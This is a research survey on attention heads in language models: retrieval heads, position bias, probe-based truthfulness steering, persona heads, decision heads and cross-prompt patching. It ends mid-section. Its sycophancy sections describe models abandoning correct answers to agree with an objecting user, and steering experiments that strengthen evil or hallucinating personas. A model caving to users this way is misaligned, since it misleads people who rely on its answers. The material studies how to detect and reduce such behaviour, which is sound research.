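In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) used the needle-in-a-haystack test, which hides a sentence (the needle) in long, unrelated text and asks the model about it. One needle was the claim that the best way to spend a sunny day in San Francisco is to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park. A head counts as copying a token if the position it attends to most is inside the needle and holds the token that the model writes next.

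retrieval score = needle tokens the head copies / all needle tokens

Suppose the needle has ten tokens and the model repeats them all. A head scores 0.9 if it attends most to the right needle token nine times out of ten, and 0.1 if it does so once. Wu and colleagues averaged the score over about 600 tests per model, with texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens and the needle at ten different depths. They called a head a retrieval head if its average was above 0.1.

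In models from the Llama 2, Mistral, Yi and Qwen1.5 families, 3–6% of heads passed this threshold, and 45–73% scored zero. Further training for chat or for longer texts mostly kept the same heads. Scores in a base model and in versions derived from it had a correlation above 0.8.

The researchers then masked heads and tested the models on new needles. Masking the top 50 retrieval heads, about 5% of the total, pushed every model's score below 50, while masking random heads did much less harm. With fewer heads masked, answers were often incomplete, mentioning the sandwich but not the park. In Mistral-7B-Instruct, masking retrieval heads also lowered scores on questions about recent news articles by as much as 23.1%. It hardly affected answers the model gave directly from memory, but it harmed step-by-step reasoning, in which the model must refer back to the question and its own earlier steps.

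The score does not cleanly separate retrieval heads from induction heads. Once the model has written "eat a", an induction head can attend to whatever followed those words in the needle, which counts toward its score. Only the start of the answer requires the model to find the needle from the question alone.

### Other definitions find other heads

A head could also help by locating a passage that the model then paraphrases. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, therefore ignored copying and measured how much attention the question gives to the relevant passages:

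query-focused score = total attention from question tokens to relevant passages / number of question tokens

They averaged this score over 70 examples from a test of memory for long chat histories. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the top 32 heads on this score included only 8 of the top 32 on the copying score. Masking the 32 query-focused heads made the model fail the needle test almost completely. Masking the 32 copying heads did much less damage, even though they were found using the needle test. The two top-64 lists share 32 heads, so part of the disagreement is about ranking.

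Zhang and colleagues also used the attention of 16 query-focused heads to select passages for the model to read. They tested this on a set of claims about whole books, which they had not used to find the heads. The model scored 44.4 when it read the top five passages. Using the attention of all heads to select passages gave 42.3, so choosing specific heads helped slightly.

In *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) applied the copying criterion to one generated token at a time. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 13 heads met it on an average token, but 238 of the 1,024 heads met it at least once. They also measured the overlap between the active heads and a fixed list of the highest-scoring heads, as the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either. It was 0.35 for the top 20 and 0.12 for the top 100. They conclude that even a long fixed list leaves out most of the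 active heads.

However, nearly all the heads active on a typical token must be in the top 100. If 13 heads are active and all of them are in the top 100, the overlap reaches its maximum of 13/100, or 0.13, and the measured value is 0.124. The active set does change quickly within that list, with an average overlap of only 0.28 between consecutive tokens.

Lin and colleagues also found that masking the heads active at each token did more damage than masking a similar number from the fixed list. But this method has a large advantage, because they chose those heads by first running the model normally and seeing which ones attended to the token it was about to copy. In a more practical test, they used five heads to select the text a model could read while answering questions that combine several facts. Choosing new heads at each step instead of using a fixed five raised Llama-3.1-8B's score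 from 0.510 to 0.559 but lowered Llama-3.2-3B's from 0.539 to 0.499. Three other models gained less than 0.02.

All of these scores measure where a head reads, not what it writes. Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, measured how much a head raises the logit of the correct answer by reading a particular token:

contribution = u · (a W v)

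Here a is the attention weight on the token, v is its value vector, W is the head's output matrix, and u is the correct answer's unembedding vector. A head's score is its total contribution from the needle minus its average contribution from an equally long stretch of other text.

This matters when the answer differs from the text that identifies it. Suppose a needle connects Yuki with the Eiffel Tower, and the question is who has been to Paris. In the paper's illustration, one head puts 0.30 of its attention on "Eiffel Tower" but adds nothing to the logit of "Yuki", while another puts only 0.08 there and adds 1.3 to that logit.

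Gema and colleagues tested the score on questions of this kind, with texts of 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. They disabled heads by replacing their queries with an average query, so the question could no longer affect where the heads read. The table shows how closely Qwen3-8B's answers matched the correct ones, on a scale from 0 to 1, in 800 tests not used to select the heads.

| Method of choosing the 50 disabled heads | Score |
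|---|---|
| None disabled | 0.401 |
| Copying score from these questions | 0.337 |
| Copying score from the ordinary needle test | 0.292 |
| Attention to the needle compared with other text | 0.148 |
| Logit contribution | 0.000 |

The attention comparison in the fourth row uses the same subtraction as the new score but ignores the heads' outputs. It accounts for about half of the improvement over the ordinary copying score. In Gemma-3-27B, it worked better than the full method: disabling 20 heads chosen by attention left a score of 0.118, compared with 0.369 for heads chosen by logit contribution.

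To check whether disabling any heads that raise the right answer's logit would hurt performance, Gema and colleagues disabled heads that raise it mainly by reading text outside the needle. Performance stayed close to normal. Disabling the top heads left simple arithmetic and recall of memorised facts almost intact, so the damage was specific to retrieval. On other long-document tasks, choosing heads by logit contribution had a less consistent advantage over choosing them by copying score. Across six models and two benchmarks, disabling the heads chosen by logit contribution did the most damage in only 6 of 12 cases.

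Even retrieval heads are better understood as a group. Only two of Qwen3-8B's top ten also ranked in the top ten by activation patching, so the collapse after removing 50 heads doesn't show that each one matters.

### Can retrieval heads predict mistakes?

Wu and colleagues observed that when a model invented an answer, its retrieval heads mostly attended to the first token, the usual attention sink. Lin and colleagues suggest treating this inactivity as a warning that a model is making something up, but they did not test this. They trained a small network to identify the active heads, but not to predict whether the answer would be right. The network used the model's final hidden state and reached an F1 score of 0.83 in Llama-3.1-8B.

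Models can also answer incorrectly when their retrieval heads are active. Wu and colleagues saw models extract the wrong passage while active retrieval heads focused on the wrong place. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *DYSCO* that a model can fail even when these heads identify the right text. They gave Qwen3-8B a list of links between points and asked it to follow a path, looking up one link at a time. As the list grew to 32,000 tokens, accuracy on a single step fell from over 90% to about 20%. For most steps, the query-focused heads still ranked the correct link in the top 5%.

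A warning based on this ranking would therefore miss many errors. The amount of attention on the correct link is more promising, because it fell along with accuracy. But longer lists lower both, so the trend doesn't show whether attention differs between right and wrong answers at a given length.

### Boosting what the heads find

Since the heads could still find the right link, Ye and colleagues used them to direct the rest of the model. Their method, DySCO, does the following for each token the model writes:

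1. It runs the model as far as the middle layers, averages the attention of the query-focused heads over the text, and blends the result with the average from earlier steps.
2. It selects the smallest set of tokens that together receive 95% or 97.5% of this attention, up to a limit of 8,192.
3. It adds a constant, ln β, to the attention scores of those tokens in every head and runs the whole model to produce the next token.

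DySCO's boost works like InstABoost's, but the model's own heads choose which text to boost, and the choice can change at every step. On Qwen3-8B, the researchers compared DySCO with versions that used random heads or kept the first selection of tokens throughout.

| Method | Path following, 16K tokens | Reasoning over documents, 64K | Multiple choice on long texts, 128K |
|---|---|---|---|
| No boost | 19 | 43.4 | 61 |
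| DySCO | 33 | 51.2 | 66 |
| Random heads | 20 | 47.0 | 63 |
| First selection kept | 23 | 47.5 | 64 |

Almost all of the gain on path following depends on using the right heads, but random heads gave nearly half of the gain on document reasoning, perhaps because many heads carry a weak signal about relevance. On path following in 32,000 tokens of text, DySCO raised Qwen3-8B's score only from 1 to 2, although it raised the larger Qwen3-32B's score from 21 to 33.

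DySCO increases the computation for each generated token by about 60%. But most of the computation goes into processing the prompt when it is long, so the total rises by only 4–6% for an 8,000-token answer to a 128,000-token prompt.

### Training with retrieval heads masked

Ma and Okazaki (2026), in *From Interpretability to Performance*, used retrieval heads to train a model instead of changing its attention at run time. Their method, RetMask, collects two answers to each of a large number of ordinary chat prompts, one from the normal model and one from the same model with its retrieval heads masked. It then trains the model to prefer the normal answers, using a standard method called direct preference optimisation:

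loss = −log σ(β [log(p(normal) / p₀(normal)) − log(p(masked) / p₀(masked))])

Here p is the probability the model assigns to an answer during training, p₀ is the probability it assigned before training, σ is a function that converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant that controls how far the model may move from its starting point. The loss falls when the normal answer gains probability relative to the masked one.

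Any training of this kind might improve a model, so Ma and Okazaki also took the rejected answers from other sources. The table gives scores on a benchmark of seven kinds of long-document task, with prompts of 128,000 tokens.

| Source of rejected answers | Llama-3.1-8B, average | Llama-3.1-8B, ranking passages | Llama-3.1-8B, summaries | Qwen3-8B, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 46.40 | 13.73 | 27.81 | 44.73 |
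| Retrieval heads masked (RetMask) | 48.68 | 18.16 | 33.45 | 45.62 |
| Other heads masked | 47.19 | 11.38 | 34.62 | 45.48 |
| Random heads masked | 47.04 | 10.79 | 34.10 | 45.86 |
| Smaller model | 47.53 | 13.44 | 33.12 | 45.51 |

RetMask raised Llama-3.1-8B's scores by an average of 2.28 points. Using a smaller model's answers, with no heads masked, raised them by 1.13, so about half of the improvement doesn't require knowing anything about retrieval heads. Summaries improved about as much with every source of answers. Passage ranking improved only with RetMask, which is much better evidence for the heads' role. A second set of chat prompts gave similar results.

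The training also changed the intended heads, even though its prompts averaged only 64 tokens. In Llama, the average retrieval score rose by 0.051 for the masked heads and by 0.001 for the others. Most scores on general tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming stayed about the same.

In Qwen3-8B, masking random heads did slightly better than RetMask at 128,000 tokens, so this result is no evidence that the choice of heads mattered. The choice seemed to matter at 8,000 tokens, where RetMask scored 53.77, the untrained model 53.20, and random masking 49.99.

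Ma and Okazaki point out that retrieval is concentrated in fewer heads in Llama than in Qwen. Masking those heads damages Llama's answers more, which gives the model a clearer contrast to learn from during training. They suggest checking this concentration to predict whether RetMask will help a model. The idea is plausible, but they tested only four models.

### Full attention only where it is needed

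Ordinary attention compares each token with every earlier one, so the computation it requires grows with the square of the text's length. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads? (2026)* describes a way to save memory by keeping the full context only for retrieval heads, since most other heads attend to nearby text.

Tan and colleagues' design, HydraHead, keeps full attention in a quarter of Qwen3-1.7B's heads and replaces it with linear attention in the rest. Linear attention compresses the earlier text into a summary of fixed size. The computation it needs grows only in proportion to the text's length, but the summary can lose exact details such as a number.

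To decide which heads should keep full attention, Tan and colleagues first used activation patching between prompts with different hidden answers. They then used path patching to find earlier heads that feed the important ones. Only 29 of the 448 heads (6.5%) were critical for retrieval, and they were spread over many layers. After converting the other heads, the researchers retrained the model and compared several ways of choosing the quarter that kept full attention. The table shows accuracy at finding a single hidden item.

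| Heads that keep full attention | 16K–32K tokens | 64K–256K tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Random, equal number in each layer | 87.07% | 65.33% |
| Most important, equal number in each layer | 91.13% | 65.22% |
| Random, from any layer | 59.40% | 32.96% |
| Most important, from any layer | 98.70% | 81.73% |

Choosing the most important heads from the whole model worked best by a wide margin. But when every layer had to keep the same number of full-attention heads, important heads did no better than random ones on the longest texts. Much of the benefit on those texts may come from putting full attention in the right layers. One could test this by choosing heads at random while keeping the same number in each layer as the best design.

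*Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations (2026)* used this kind of control in an ablation study. Removing heads chosen for finding the next relevant entry did more harm than removing the same number of heads from the same layers. Here, at least, the effect depended on which heads were removed, not just on their depth.

### Do models ignore the middle of a long prompt?

Common advice is to put important material at the start or end of a long prompt, because models ignore the middle. This advice goes back to *Lost in the Middle*, by Nelson Liu and colleagues, who gave models a question and a set of documents, only one of which contained the answer, and varied that document's position. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5's accuracy could drop by more than 20 points when the document was in the middle.

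The usual explanation is that attention has the same U shape as accuracy. *Position Bias Correction is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting (2026)* attributes this explanation to Hsieh and colleagues, who argued that tokens near either end receive a lot of attention whether or not they are relevant. According to *Information Representation Fairness in Long-Document Embeddings (2026)*, they measured this by moving one dummy passage through about 20 positions and recording the attention it received at each. Since the passage stayed the same, the differences must come from its position. This is good evidence of a bias in attention, but it doesn't show that the bias causes the errors.

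*Lost in the Middle at Birth (2026)* traces the problem to the architecture. It shows mathematically that, before any training, tokens in the middle of the input have the least influence on a deep transformer's output. In the first 100 training steps, this dip in influence deepened relative to the influence of the last token. Later training can still counteract the dip, so a finished model may not have it.

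Other kinds of model can have a different position bias. *Prefilling-dLLM (2026)* tested Dream-7B, a diffusion language model whose tokens can attend to both earlier and later tokens. In texts of up to 4,000 tokens, the model answered perfectly wherever the relevant document was placed. In longer texts, it did better when the document was close to the answer, and placing the document at the beginning gave no advantage.

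Li and colleagues repeated the original kind of test on newer models, using 20 documents and placing the relevant one in five positions. The table shows the gap in percentage points between the best and worst positions when the models did not use extended reasoning.

| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.8 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.8 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 3.8 |
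| DeepSeek-V4 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 2.7 |

Most models still did slightly better when the document was at the start or end, but the effect was far smaller than in GPT-3.5. Chance also inflates the gaps between the best and worst of the five positions a little, because there will be a gap even if position makes no difference. Letting DeepSeek's models reason at length before answering made their accuracy more even across positions.

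The bias may matter even less in practical search systems. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling (2026)* cites evidence that it becomes marginal there, because position affects misleading passages as well as relevant ones.

The claim that models ignore the middle is out of date as a general rule, at least for prompts with a few documents. The twenty documents in the test take up only a small part of the text that large models now accept, so the test doesn't rule out a stronger effect in prompts of 100,000 tokens or more. Length can also cause errors without any bias towards the start or end of the prompt, and Qwen3-8B failed at path following well before 100,000 tokens. For a model like this, removing irrelevant text is probably more useful than moving the important parts to the start or end.

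## Heads linked to truthfulness, sycophancy and style

A retrieval head has a visible target, because the right passage is somewhere in the prompt. Truthfulness, deference and tone have no such target, so checking what a head attends to won't reveal which heads are behind them. Most studies of these qualities use probes instead, in three steps:

1. Run the model on examples that have the quality (true answers, say) and examples that lack it, and train a probe on the output of each head.
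2. Rank the heads by how well their probes classify examples left out of the training, and keep the best ones.
3. While the model writes, add a vector to the output of each chosen head, in the direction that separates the two kinds of example.

Only the third step can provide causal evidence. But if the model then becomes more truthful, this may be because the chosen heads represent truth, or just because intervening on them is an effective way to change the model's output.

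### Inference-Time Intervention

The best-known version of this recipe comes from Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*. They used TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. In LLaMA-7B, the best of the 1,024 probes told true answers from false ones 83.3% of the time, while many others did no better than chance. The edit to a chosen head is:

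h′ = h + ασθ

Here h is the head's output before the output matrix, θ is the direction, σ is the standard deviation of the head's normal outputs along that direction, and α sets the strength. The best direction ran from the head's average output on false answers to its average on true ones. Li and colleagues chose 48 heads and α = 15, which shifts each head's output by 15 standard deviations, far outside its usual range.

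A model can be perfectly truthful by always answering "I have no comment", so the main score multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones.

| Model | Truthful, before | Truthful, after | Truthful × informative, before | Truthful × informative, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 31.6% | 45.1% | 30.5% | 42.3% |
| Alpaca | 32.7% | 66.6% | 32.5% | 65.1% |
| Vicuna | 55.6% | 88.6% | 51.5% | 74.0% |

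Alpaca and Vicuna are both instruction-tuned versions of LLaMA-7B. Alpaca became more truthful with almost no loss of informativeness, but dividing the scores shows that Vicuna's share of informative answers fell from about 93% to 84%. *Steering When Necessary* (2025) found the same trade-off in the chat version of Llama 2 7B, where editing more heads or editing them more strongly made answers more truthful but less informative.

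The direction matters, since random directions left LLaMA-7B's combined score at 31.2%. Editing all the heads instead of the selected ones gave 35.4%. But when Li and colleagues limited each method to 5% of the questions, putting worked examples in the prompt scored 49.5%, compared with 43.5% for the edit.

The TruthfulQA directions also raised accuracy on three other benchmarks without any retuning, from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions, from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA and from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU. So the directions are not purely an artefact of TruthfulQA. The Natural Questions and TriviaQA tests only checked whether the model gave the right answer a higher probability than a plausible false one written by GPT-4, which is easier than writing the right answer.

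Li and colleagues don't claim to understand the mechanism, and their results can't establish one, because the added term ασθ is the same whatever the head attends to, even if it attends only to the attention sink. Summed over the chosen heads, the term is one fixed vector per layer, which the researchers note could be stored permanently in the model's weights. The edit's success is therefore evidence about a direction at a certain layer, and only indirectly about the head that supplied the direction.

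### Random heads can work as well

In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) selected 16 heads in Alpaca by probe accuracy and compared them with 16 random sets of the same size. The original edit worked much better on the probe-selected heads, and it had no noticeable effect on many of the random sets.

But that comparison is biased against the random heads, because if a head's probe is poor, the direction estimated from the same outputs will be mostly noise. Wang and Veitch therefore trained the added vectors directly, to make true answers more likely and false ones less likely. With these vectors, random heads often did as well as the selected ones, and about as well as an edit to all the heads. When Wang and Veitch edited 24 random heads one at a time, five matched the edit to all heads, and none of those five had high probe accuracy.

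Hase and colleagues found that successfully editing a fact in an MLP layer doesn't show that the model stores the fact there, and this result extends that finding to heads. However, the strength of the trained edit at each token depends on the outputs of every head in the layer, even though the edit writes through the chosen head alone. A "single-head" edit can therefore use information that the head doesn't have. Training may also build a new route to truthful answers instead of using an existing one. Even so, the original inference doesn't hold, because it required the probe-selected heads to do better than random ones. They mostly didn't, keeping only a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions.

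### Caving in when the user objects

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of the facts. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026) studied one form of it, in which the model answers a TruthfulQA question correctly but switches to a wrong answer after the user replies, "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" The caving rate is the share of correct first answers that the model changes to wrong ones after this reply.

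They trained probes on every attention head and on each layer's residual stream and MLP output. In Gemma-3-4B, the best residual-stream probe reached 99.6% accuracy and the best MLP probe 97.3%. Head probes were accurate only for a small group of heads in the middle layers. Some of this accuracy may reflect tone. In the paper's example, only the sycophantic reply opens with an apology, so a probe trained on activations from the reply could succeed by detecting the apology.

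Next they steered each kind of component away from sycophancy. The table gives caving rates.

| Method | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 40.7% | 51.7% |
| System prompt asking for truthfulness | 40.7% | 37.5% |
| Random direction, heads | 45.1% | 42.7% |
| Probe direction, heads | 34.4% | 25.0% |
| Probe direction, MLP | 43.9% | 44.4% |
| Probe direction, residual stream | 41.2% | 44.2% |

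The most accurate probe was on the residual stream, but steering there had no effect on Gemma and no more effect on Llama than steering in a random direction. Detecting sycophancy at some point in a model is therefore not enough to control it there.

Steering the heads halved Llama's caving rate, although steering in a random direction also lowered it by about nine percentage points. The evidence for an effect in Gemma is much weaker. All the percentages are consistent with a test set of 164 questions, a fifth of the benchmark. If that is the size, Gemma lost 35 of 86 correct answers before steering and 31 of 90 after it, a difference that chance could easily produce. Chance is unlikely to explain Llama's change, from 44 of 85 to 21 of 84.

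The accuracy of Gemma's second answers also rose, from 42.6% to 53.6%. More than half of this gain came from questions that the model first answered wrongly and then corrected, so the edit did more than help the model stick to its first answers.

On other benchmarks the benefit was smaller and less consistent. For Gemma, caving fell from 52.0% to 44.4% on MMLU, but only from 52.4% to 51.5% on ARC. For Llama, it fell from 63.9% to 58.8% on MMLU and from 53.4% to 46.7% on ARC. The system prompt reduced Llama's caving on MMLU slightly more than steering did, to 58.3%, and required no access to the model's internals.

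Genadi and colleagues compared the attention of the 32 Gemma heads with the best probes and the 32 with the worst. While the model wrote its apology and second answer, the heads with the best probes attended mostly to the user's objection and the apology, while the others spread their attention over the whole dialogue. The researchers suggest that steering works by reducing the weight that the model gives to the objection. The experiment doesn't test this, because steering changes a head's output after the head has attended. The objection and the apology are also the most recent parts of the dialogue, so these heads may just attend more to nearby text. The researchers treat the attention patterns as a correlation.

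Steering Gemma along a truthfulness direction, as in Inference-Time Intervention, improved both its first and second answers but did not change how often it caved. The two sets of 32 best heads shared about a third of their members. Despite its name, a "truthful direction" that makes answers more accurate evidently does not control honesty in general.

### Three heads that carry a persona

Steering the residual stream often makes the model's text worse. Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues argue in *Steering at the Source* (2026) that this happens because the stream mixes the outputs of all earlier components, so a vector taken from it contains much unrelated information. They looked for the place where a persona first enters the stream.

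They didn't use probes. They ran each model with system prompts that called for a persona and with neutral ones, and took the difference between the average activity in the two cases. The six personas were evil, sycophantic, hallucinating, humorous, passionate and "loser", meaning chronically helpless. In the residual stream, the direction of this difference changed sharply at one attention layer and then stayed nearly constant. Within that layer, they scored each head by how much it contributed to the layer's overall difference:

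contribution = (head's difference vector) · (whole layer's difference vector)

Three heads stood out for every persona, in layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B and in layer 14 of Llama 3.1 8B. The paper calls them Style Modulation Heads.

Another language model graded each output from 0 to 100 for the persona and for coherence. The table compares places to steer by the highest average persona grade each method reached from a neutral prompt while coherence stayed at 80 or above.

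| Where the vector is added | Humorous, Qwen2.5-7B | "Loser", Llama 3.1 8B | Hallucinating, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream after the MLP | 17.8 | 40.4 | 26.4 |
| Residual stream after attention | 29.6 | 45.6 | 56.3 |
| Whole attention output | 28.9 | 50.6 | 36.3 |
| The three heads | 60.7 | 53.8 | 38.5 |
| The three heads and heads opposing them | 41.1 | 43.3 | 25.9 |

Izawa and colleagues tried both strengthening and suppressing each of six personas. Steering the three heads gave the best result in 11 of 12 cases for Qwen and 9 of 12 for Llama. The three exceptions in Llama were attempts to make the model more evil, more sycophantic or more prone to hallucination. When they strengthened these harmful personas, steering the residual stream also sometimes did less damage to MMLU scores and instruction following.

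This result is at least as much about which vector to use as about where to steer, though the paper presents it as the latter. A fixed vector added to three heads' outputs enters the residual stream at the same point as one added to that layer's whole attention output, but it leaves out whatever the other heads contributed. This fits the researchers' view that unrelated material causes the damage, but it doesn't require the three heads to be doing anything during the steering.

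Ablation gives better evidence of the heads' role. When prompts asked Qwen for a persona, zeroing the high-scoring heads in layers 20, 15 and 19 sharply reduced the persona grade, while removing random heads did not. Coherence and MMLU scores stayed stable. So the model relies on these heads to adopt a persona. Since the same three heads matter for humour, malice and helplessness, they probably pass on whatever manner the system prompt sets, which makes names like "sycophancy head" or "evil head" misleading.

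A stable or improved MMLU score, like the one Li and colleagues reported, is poor evidence that a steered model still writes well. When Izawa and colleagues steered the residual stream, MMLU scores moved by no more than 0.5% for five of the six personas, even at strengths that made the text incoherent.

In two larger models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, such heads were spread over several layers, so having only three may be a feature of smaller models.

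### Heads chosen by the words they write

*Head Pursuit* (Basile, Maiorca and colleagues, 2025) selects heads by the words that best describe their outputs. Whereas the logit lens translates one output vector at a time, this method approximates a head's outputs on many prompts together, using combinations of the unembedding vectors of a few words. For one head in Mistral-7B, these words include "December", "July", "April", "October" and "February". To find heads for a concept, the paper allows only words for that concept, such as the names of countries, and ranks heads by how much of the variation in their outputs these words explain.

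Their edit multiplies a head's own output by −1 to suppress a concept or by 5 to enhance it. Unlike a fixed vector, this edit depends on what the head writes, so it has no effect if the head writes nothing. Multiplying by −1 goes further than ablation because it pushes the model away from the concept as well as removing the head's support for it.

Reversing eight heads chosen for country names, 0.8% of Mistral's total, noticeably lowered its scores on trivia questions whose answer is a country. Kadem and Zheng report that this left other categories unharmed, but in the original experiment scores on the remaining questions also fell, only more slowly. Reversing heads chosen with the ordinary logit lens lowered scores on both groups equally, so the selection method determined whether the important heads it found were specific to countries.

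According to the abstract, editing as few as 1% of heads is enough, though several of the larger effects took 16 or 32 heads. On prompts meant to provoke offensive text, reversing 32 heads cut the number of toxic outputs to 66% of normal on one benchmark and 49% on another. Reversing random heads instead gave 113% and 95%. A drop in toxicity doesn't by itself show that the remaining text was useful.

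The image-captioning tests also measured quality. In LLaVA-NeXT-7B, a model that describes pictures, reversing 16 heads almost eliminated colour words, so "A small dachshund wearing a pink sweater" became "A small dachshund wearing a sweater". Caption quality stayed above 80% of its original level. Multiplying 32 heads by 5 raised the number of colour, sentiment or quantity words by more than 60%, with only a small loss of quality. This comes close to control, since most of the rest of the caption stayed the same.

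Basile and colleagues also tested whether the heads have the stated role by selecting them on one set of images and reversing them on another. Reversing heads chosen for handwritten digits damaged the model's reading of house numbers and of traffic signs, many of which show speed limits. The pictures have little in common apart from the numbers, so the damage seems to follow the concept. That would be unexpected if the selected heads were just convenient places to disturb the model.

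### Redirecting heads that choose between options

Two studies from 2026 use a claim about what a head does to derive a specific wrong answer. In *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) gave models four-option questions, each preceded by a passage arguing for a wrong option. They traced successful persuasion to one or two "decision heads" in each model. In their account, a decision head copies whichever option it attends to, and the passage changes where the head attends.

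The account implies that restoring the head's attention should undo most of the persuasion, without changing its values. In Llama 3 8B, Sun and colleagues took the attention pattern of head 24 in layer 17 from a run without the passage and inserted it into the persuaded run. The probability of the right option rose by 42.1 percentage points, compared with 47.3 when they restored the head's whole output.

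They then trained a small correction to the keys these heads read, so that the heads would attend more to the correct option than to the one the passage argued for. Accuracy under persuasion rose by 12 to 41 points across four models, while about 95–96% of the answers given without persuasion stayed the same. The same training on random heads in the same layers had a negligible effect.

Wang and Veitch found the opposite for truthfulness, where trained edits to random heads also worked, probably because their edit could write any vector through the chosen head. The key correction can change only where a head attends, so it helps only if the head already copies the option it attends to. An edit's success therefore reveals more about the head when the edit is more restricted.

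*A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to a more unusual task. The prompt lists ten numbered words and states that a researcher may have altered the model's internal activity at one of them. The model must answer with that word's number or "none". In some runs, the researchers add a vector for an unrelated concept to the residual stream at one word. This doesn't change the text, so the model can answer correctly only by using its internal state. Across different sets of labels, three models identified the right position in 44–66% of altered runs, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten. Random vectors of the same size almost never led to a correct answer.

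Zou and colleagues patched heads one at a time and found one or two in each model that mattered most for naming the right position. They called these router heads. If a router head's output indicates the position it attends to, then forcing it to attend elsewhere should change the model's answer to the new position. They tested this by altering the activity at one word and making the router heads put all their attention on the token just after a different word.

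| Model | Reports the redirected position | Reports the altered position | Reports another position | Says "none" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 63% | 2% | 2% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70% | 4% | 8% | 18% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 36% | 28% | 6% | 31% |

Nothing had happened at the redirected position, so the models were confidently wrong in the way the mechanism implies. If the intervention had only made answers worse in general, the errors would have been spread over nine positions. The effect also persisted when the researchers shuffled the labels, so the heads don't depend on a fixed link between the third word and the number 2. Gemma is a partial exception, because with digits in their normal order it still named the altered position more often (47%) than the redirected one (36%).

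A separate set of 32 heads in earlier layers, which Zou and colleagues call gate heads, explains the many "none" answers. These heads affect whether the model reports any position at all. In Gemma, resetting them to their state in an unaltered run raised the share of "none" answers from 24% to 81%. Also giving the router heads outputs from an altered run lowered the share only to 74%. When the gate heads had activity from a run with one altered position and the router heads had activity from a run with another, the models named the router heads' position in 38–40% of trials and the gate heads' position in 3–5%.

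The router heads are not specific to introspection. Head 24 in layer 17 of Llama is also the decision head from the persuasion study, which used the slightly older Llama 3. Both studies also identified heads 29 and 31 of layer 24 in Qwen3-4B, and head 11 of layer 29 in Gemma-3-12B. The simplest reading is that these heads pick one item from a list of options, whatever the question is about. That account is more credible because it holds in two quite different tasks, but it implies that other parts of the model detect the altered activity.

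Both studies limit the model to a one-token answer from a short list. Zou and colleagues also kept only the 300 concepts that their models located most accurately, so the accuracy figures don't describe concepts in general. It is unknown whether decision heads contribute when a model gives in to a user in ordinary conversation, which has no lettered options for the heads to attend to.

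## Moving a head's state from one prompt to another

In the persuasion study, moving the decision heads' attention pattern from one run to another changed the answer as their supposed role implied. Researchers often assign roles on weaker evidence. They find that removing a head harms a task, that a probe can read task information from its output, and that restoring the output repairs the harm. If such a head holds an instruction such as "add", that instruction should also work in other prompts. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, tested this prediction and found no head that clearly supported it.

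### Four kinds of evidence

Quirke separates four properties that a head can have:

- Necessity: removing the head damages the task.
- Decodability: a probe can read task information from the head's output.
- Ablation reversal: after removing the head, putting back its normal output in the same prompt repairs the damage.
- Cross-prompt transfer: the head's output from a prompt that asks for one computation makes the model perform that computation in a prompt that asks for another.

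Quirke measures ablation reversal by the share of the damage that the restoration repairs:

recovery = (damage from removal − damage left after restoration) / damage from removal

Restoring a head's output at only the prompt tokens or only the answer tokens shows when the model depends on the head. It doesn't identify what the head contributes, because the restored output contains everything the head normally writes on that prompt.

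To test transfer, one might take a head's output from "What time is it 3 hours after 5:00?" and insert it into "What time is it 3 hours before 5:00?" If the output carries the instruction to add, the model should move from 2:00 towards 8:00. But the output could also carry the answer 8:00 itself, or general features of the first prompt. Quirke uses three controls to separate these possibilities:

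- In the same-computation control, both prompts ask for the same computation in different forms. The patch brings no new instruction, so any effect must come from something else.
- In the same-answer control, the prompts ask for different computations but have the same answer. If this patch has a similar effect, the effect isn't specific to the computation.
- In the random control, the patch is a random change of the same size, which shows how much any disturbance of that size would do.

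A transfer counts only if it beats the controls and changes which answer the model ranks first.

### Adding and subtracting hours

Quirke studied instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on five kinds of question: arithmetic, comparisons, properties of digits, dates and clock times. For each kind, Quirke looked for heads whose removal hurt performance on that kind more than on any other.

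Clock times in Qwen looked like a favourable case. Removing the five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875 nats, which divides its probability by about 6.5. Removing them lowered it by at most 0.486 nats for any other kind of question. Head 0.0, the first head in the first layer, ranked highest. Restoring its output at the prompt's tokens repaired 82% of the damage from removing it, while restoring it at the answer's tokens repaired only 6%.

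Quirke then moved this head's output from addition prompts to subtraction prompts. The log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.209 nats, more than tripling its probability. Without a control, it would look as though moving the output had transferred addition.

In the same-computation control, however, the patch brought no new instruction, yet the score of the source prompt's answer rose by 1.338 nats, slightly more than with the original patch. The cause must therefore be something that both patches carry, rather than the instruction to add. The scores of impossible answers also rose, which suggests that the patch moved general content from the source prompt.

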